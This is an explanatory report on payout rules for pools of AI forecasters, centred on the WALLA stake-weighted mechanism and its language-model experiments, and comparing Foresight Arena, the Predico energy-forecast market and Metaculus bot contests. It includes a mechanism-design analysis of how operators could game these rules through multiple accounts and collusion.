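- how accurate the odds are a quarter of the way through, halfway through and at the close;
- whether unlikely outcomes attract too much money; and
- how much of the winnings goes to forecasters whose clues were useless.

To check honesty, the experimenter could also ask each forecaster for a private probability. Paying for both the probability and the bet might encourage forecasters to use one to hedge the other. It would be safer to pick one of the two at random after each question and pay only for that. A forecaster that privately reports 80% but bets against the event at even odds is either bluffing or expects the odds to change, and the experimenter might be able to tell which from its later bets.

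The trial should let some operators open extra accounts and bet on both sides, because this is one of the most likely ways for the rule to fail. On some questions, the stakes should be large enough to make such strategies worth the effort.

Running the same questions in every pool saves a lot of time. Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 in the average Brier score. If the forecasts from two pools typically differ by about ten percentage points, the experiment needs roughly 800 shared questions. If each pool had different questions, it could need nearly 10,000 per pool, because some questions are much harder than others.

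An experiment with 800 questions would be easy to run using artificial clues. A second stage with real questions would take longer, since even a full season of the Metaculus bot contest has fewer than 800. It would still be necessary, because experimenters can't reproduce the timing of real news.

The most useful result would be the accuracy of the odds halfway through betting. If time weights improved it without making the closing odds much less accurate, an organiser that needs early forecasts would have good reason to use the weights. If stakes came in earlier but the halfway odds were no more accurate, the organiser would be paying forecasters to bet early without getting better forecasts.

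## Running a pool with language models

The most direct test of a wagering mechanism on language models is WALLA, which Luo and colleagues published in July 2026. It is a sealed pool in which each model submits one probability and one stake. The organiser's forecast is the average of the probabilities, weighted by stake. This works well only if the models with the most information about a question stake the most on it, so WALLA changes the weighted-score payout to encourage that.

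### The payout

A forecaster with a stake of w receives

w × (own score − baseline − c × w)

The organiser calculates the baseline from the other participants' reports and stakes. The last term is the charge of c × w² mentioned earlier, where c is a constant the organiser sets in advance.

As in a weighted-score pool, the forecaster's report affects only its own score, so honest reporting is its best strategy with any positive stake. The multiplier is now the forecaster's own stake, which removes the bias that an uncertain pool size can cause. The baseline may carry information about the event, but it changes the payoff by the same amount whatever the forecaster reports, so the proof doesn't have to assume fixed beliefs.

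It does need the others' reports to stay the same whatever the forecaster does. If Eli sees Dana's report before making his own, as in the earlier example, Dana still does best by reporting 63% instead of 70%.

Let A be the amount by which the forecaster expects to beat the baseline. Its expected payoff from staking w is wA − cw², which has a slope of A − 2cw. The slope is zero at the best stake, w = A/(2c), where the expected payoff is A²/(4c). If A is negative, the forecaster should stake nothing. An honest report gives the highest A, so it remains best when the forecaster chooses its report and stake together, provided it has enough to cover that stake.

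Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have fixed beliefs, c is 0.01 per dollar, and the baseline is the stake-weighted average of the others' scores. Each best stake depends on the other two, and they settle at these values:

| Forecaster | Report | Expected advantage | Stake | Net payoff if the event happens | Net payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 0.200 | $10.00 | +$2.72 | −$5.86 |
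| Bob | 60% | 0.066 | $3.28 | +$0.26 | −$0.11 |
| Cara | 30% | 0.210 | $10.52 | −$5.53 | +$3.95 |

Ann expects to win $2.00 from the comparison of scores and pays half of that in charges. Because the charge is added to any loss, she can lose up to $11 on a $10 stake, so the organiser should collect a deposit larger than the stake.

Ann and Cara stake about three times as much as Bob only because they disagree more with the others. A forecaster judges its advantage by its own beliefs, so an overconfident one stakes too much and gets too much weight in the published forecast. The stakes make good weights only if forecasters have learned from past results how accurate their own forecasts are.

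### Two baselines

Luo and colleagues propose two versions of WALLA with different baselines. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the other forecasters' scores. WALLA II uses the score of the others' stake-weighted average report, as in the no-arbitrage mechanism. The trade-off is the same as before, since WALLA I allows riskless profit and WALLA II can reward a forecaster when a rival becomes more accurate.

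The charge limits the riskless profit in WALLA I. If two rivals stake equal amounts on forecasts of 20% and 80%, a forecast of 50% beats their average score by 0.09 whether or not the event happens. With c at 0.01, the largest guaranteed profit from this is 20 cents, earned by staking $4.50.

WALLA II has a tougher baseline, so forecasters stake less, and one that agrees with its rivals' average stakes nothing.

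### The organiser's deficit

Neither version balances. With two forecasters, the total that the organiser pays out is

(w₁ − w₂) × (s₁ − s₂) − c × (w₁² + w₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are their scores. The organiser can lose money when the forecaster with the larger stake is right, and it makes money when that forecaster is wrong. Its worst case is a stake of 1/(2c) on a perfect forecast against a tiny stake on a completely wrong one. It then pays 1/(2c) and collects 1/(4c) in charges, for a loss of 1/(4c).

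Luo and colleagues prove that the loss can't exceed this however many forecasters take part and whatever they stake. A higher c lowers this limit but also shrinks every stake. In the example with Ann, Bob and Cara, the organiser makes a profit of about $2.56 if the event happens and $2.02 if it doesn't.

### How the models learned to stake

The experiments used two general-purpose open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and two open models specialised for medicine, Aloe and BioMistral. The small network attached to each model output a stake between 0 and 1. Setting c to 0.5 made the best stake equal to the expected advantage.

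Each network could learn from its own payouts alone. Dividing a payout by the stake and adding back c × w gives the advantage the model turned out to have. The best stake in hindsight was equal to this advantage, or zero if the advantage was negative. Training moved the network's stakes towards that value.

This method makes models stake too much. Suppose a model is equally likely to beat the baseline by 0.3 or to trail it by 0.3. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing. But the best stake in hindsight is 0.3 half the time and zero the other half, and the network learns the average, 0.15. Luo and colleagues note that their method encourages models to keep participating. Overstaking may explain why all four models lost money on average in one of the tests, although two of the losses were within the margin of error.

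The researchers recognise that models might learn to stop participating, but they expect models and questions to change often enough that no model learns exactly where it has an advantage. That may be true, but it means the pool depends partly on its participants' mistakes.

A simpler system needs no trained network. Luo and colleagues show that if forecasters are honest and always stake their whole balance, a weighted-score pool with a suitable score can reproduce Bayesian updating. Suppose two forecasters start with $1 each and report 80% and 40%. If the event happens, their balances become $1.33 and 67 cents, the same two-to-one ratio as the probabilities they gave the event. However, the score this requires isn't proper, so the pool works only if something else ensures honesty.

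### One informed copy among several

In one set of tests, every participant was a copy of the same model, and only one randomly chosen copy received useful evidence. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, a copy of Aloe was right 87.6% of the time with the relevant abstract and 63.1% without it. With four copies, equal averaging was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for WALLA I. With eight copies, equal averaging fell to 67.2%, while WALLA I reached 87.1%.

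BayesX, which the researchers built, is a harder test because good evidence makes the informed copy less confident. Each question starts with a probability of 10% or 90%, and the evidence moves the correct probability closer to 50%. Weighting models by confidence fails badly here. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the pool's forecast and the correct probability.

| Copies of Gemma 2 | Equal averaging | WALLA I | Central network | Central router |
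|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 40.8 | 24.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |

The central network takes every model's internal state as input, and the central router processes the evidence before selecting which models to rely on. An organiser dealing with independent companies could not use either.

WALLA's error almost tripled as the pool grew, even though the informed copy always staked the most, because the small stakes of the uninformed copies add up. If the informed copy stakes seven times as much as each of eleven uninformed copies, it has only 39% of the weight. This is a serious weakness for an open pool, where the organiser can't control how many uninformed forecasters enter.

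WALLA II may work better than WALLA I in large pools. With twelve copies on PubMedQA, its Brier score was 0.042 worse than that of the best copy on each question, compared with 0.060 for WALLA I and 0.018 for the central network. But on BayesX, the two versions performed about equally well.

### Four different models

The other tests put all four models in one pool. MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams, MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. For ARC-Challenge, the networks had trained only on MMLU. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the result when the researchers also calibrated all four models.

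| Questions | Equal averaging | WALLA I | Central network | WALLA I, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| MMLU | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 89.6 |
| PubMedQA, one model gets the relevant abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| PubMedQA, another model also gets an irrelevant one | 74.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 87.2 |

WALLA beat equal averaging every time and usually came close to the central network. But Gemma 2 alone scored 87.2% on MMLU and 90.4% on ARC-Challenge, slightly better than the uncalibrated pool. On PubMedQA with one relevant abstract, a method that gives more weight to models that predict the input text well scored 83.6%, also better than WALLA. That method did much worse when another model received an irrelevant abstract, and a company could manipulate it by misreporting how well its model predicted the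 text.

### Calibration

Calibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right. Calibrating only Gemma 2 reduced its average loss on MedMCQA from 0.009 to 0.005 per question. Its owner would therefore have a reason to calibrate it, but a stronger reason to keep it out of that pool, since it still lost on average after calibration.

Calibrating all four models usually gave more correct answers, but it often made the pool's probabilities worse. On MedMCQA, the average gap between the pool's confidence and its success rate rose from 7.6 to 10.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the central network. This is probably because averaging well-calibrated forecasts tends to produce one that is too cautious.

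Without calibration, a weighted geometric average reduced the gap to 2.1 points on MedMCQA but gave slightly fewer correct answers. An organiser that wants probabilities should care more about these gaps than about the number of correct answers. It could also use past results to recalibrate the pool's forecast.

### Splitting a stake in WALLA

In the experiments, no participant could misreport, collude or choose when to enter, and the paper doesn't discuss one participant entering under several identities. The results in the rest of this part follow from WALLA's payout formula and don't appear in the paper.

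A charge on the square of each stake rewards a forecaster for splitting into several accounts. Suppose c is 0.5 and a forecaster has an expected advantage of 0.1. With one account, it stakes 0.1 and expects to earn 0.005. With five accounts, it can stake 0.1 from each and expect to earn 0.025 in total, provided its rivals' stakes are so large that its own accounts barely affect the baseline.

In a smaller pool, the forecaster's accounts also compete with each other, which reduces the gain. The table assumes that the forecaster makes the same report from every account and gives each the same stake, set to maximise their total.

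| Accounts | Rivals stake 0.2 in total | Rivals stake 1 in total | Rivals' stakes are very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.500 |

The left-hand column is closest to the experiments, where models staked between 0.03 and 0.16 on average. Even there, splitting one account into several distorts the forecast. One account would have 33% of the total weight, while five would have 47% and a hundred would have 75%.

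Changing the charge wouldn't easily solve this. If the charge depends only on an account's own stake, it must be proportional to that stake for splitting to leave the total charge unchanged. But a proportional charge brings back the original problem of forecasters staking everything or nothing.

### Accounts that lose on purpose

An operator can do even better by using a second account to lower the baseline of the first. Suppose c is 0.01, rivals have staked $2.50 in total on 50%, and the operator believes the probability is 95%. With one account, it stakes $10.13 and expects to earn $1.03. If it also stakes $2.50 on 0% from a second account, it expects that account to lose $2.28. But the second stake lowers the main account's baseline enough that the main account can stake $27.63 and expect to earn $7.63, for a net gain of $5.35 across both accounts. Under WALLA II, the same trick earns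 $3.69.

In WALLA I, this kind of lie is profitable whenever the main account's stake is larger than all the other stakes combined, including the second account's. An operator with several accounts can therefore sometimes gain by lying, even though honest reporting is the best strategy for each account on its own.

An operator with three accounts can take money from the organiser without making a forecast. Suppose nobody else has staked anything in a WALLA I pool. The operator stakes $12.50 on 50% from a main account, and one cent each on 0% and 100% from two small accounts. The main account scores 0.75 whatever happens, against a baseline of 0.50, and earns $1.56 after the charge. The small accounts lose half a cent between them. The operator could repeat this on every question that no genuine forecaster wants to bet on. WALLA II blocks this version because the small accounts' average report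 is 50%, the same as the main account's.

Forecasters can also still gain by colluding. In the earlier pool of ten $10 stakes, forecasters at 20% and 80% gained $1.44 by both reporting 50%. Under WALLA I, with the same stakes, they gain $1.60.

### Foresight Arena

Other systems score AI forecasters without having them stake money. One is Foresight Arena, the commit-and-reveal contest that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe. A typical round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Each forecaster gets a Brier score and an Alpha score, which is its Brier score minus the Brier score of Polymarket's price. If the price is 60% and the forecaster reports 80%, the Alpha score is 0.96 − 0.84, or 0.12, when the event happens.

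The Alpha score keeps the incentive to be honest because the forecaster's report doesn't affect the market price. But an operator that also trades on Polymarket could push the price in the wrong direction just before the deadline, which would make its forecast look better.

Small advantages take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster that typically differs from the market by 15 points needs about 350 questions for an 80% chance of demonstrating an advantage of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an advantage of 0.01. Their April 2026 paper reports only simulated results, in which the best forecaster had an average Alpha score of 0.005 after 50 rounds, which wasn't statistically significant.

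An operator could produce a similar record by luck. The contest's relay service allows each account one entry per round, but anyone can open more accounts. Suppose market prices are accurate and close to 50%, and an operator runs 100 accounts that each report about 7 percentage points above or below the price at random. After 350 questions, the best account would have an Alpha score of about 0.0045.

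### Markets for energy forecasts

Energy companies already pay for machine forecasts through a shared market. In *Collaborative Forecasting Platform*, Carstens, Andrade and colleagues (2026) report on a year of forecasting wind and solar power in Belgium with Predico, a platform that belongs to the research institute INESC TEC and the grid company Elia. Predico runs a daily market that combines suppliers' forecasts and, according to LF Energy (2026), rewards the suppliers for accuracy.

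INESC TEC's *Predico Rulebook* says that the platform rejects forecasts submitted after the deadline and counts only each supplier's last valid one. Suppliers therefore have little reason to settle on a forecast until the deadline is near.

Jungle's *Powering Renewable Intelligence* reports that in a trial from January to May, the combined forecast was 7% better than the existing benchmark for offshore wind and 4.7% better than the best commercial forecaster on the platform. Jungle sells forecasts through Predico, so it has an interest in the result, but the improvement is plausible. In the market that Vitali and Pinson tested on Belgian wind data, the combined forecast's error for the middle of the predicted range was 5% lower than the best single model's.

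Vitali and Pinson's market gives each of N sellers the following share of the client's payment:

(1/N) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

The market applies this formula separately to the day's score and to a long-term average score. In the wind test, the long-term average determined 70% of the payment. All the scores were close to 1, so the nine sellers each received about £11 of the daily £100. A seller could therefore nearly double its payment by entering the same forecast under a second name. Once the second account had built up its long-term score, which would take some months, the seller would receive two of ten nearly equal shares, or about £20. Vitali and Pinson say that they haven't considered multiple identities or collusion, and their simulated sellers didn't behave strategically.

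In their results, one model had a large weight in the combined forecast because it added useful information, but it came eighth out of nine in total pay. Paying for accuracy doesn't reward a forecaster for correcting the others' mistakes, and WALLA has the same problem. Suppose one forecaster is always 5 points too high and another is always 10 points too low. An average with two-thirds of the weight on the first and one-third on the second would be exactly right. But in a WALLA pool, the second forecaster expects to lose and should stake nothing, so the organiser wouldn't get the correction.

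Vitali and Pinson explain that paying for each forecaster's contribution would mean giving up at least one desirable property, such as honest reporting or a balanced budget.

### Contests and leaderboards

Metaculus' contests show how operators adjust their systems' forecasts when money depends on the score. The *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covers 39 developers from the autumn 2025 contest, 29 of them prize winners. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the practice that best separated the more successful winners from the others was capping forecasts, so that a bot never reports a probability too close to 0 or 1. A cap can make a bot's forecasts more honest if the bot is overconfident, but it can also hedge against a very bad score. The organiser can't tell from the reports alone which purpose a cap serves.

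In the same analysis, recalibrating bots' forecasts improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Expected profit in a WALLA pool grows with the square of the advantage, so a forecaster whose advantage rose by that amount, from 0.05 to 0.066, would expect to earn 74% more.

Some leaderboards avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which AI systems forecast 1,515 yes-or-no questions and 392 numerical ones, using a saved copy of the internet from before the answers were known. An organiser could use such questions to compare payout rules in days instead of months. The organiser would have to exclude any model whose training data included the outcomes, because it would look like an excellent forecaster and learn to stake far too much.
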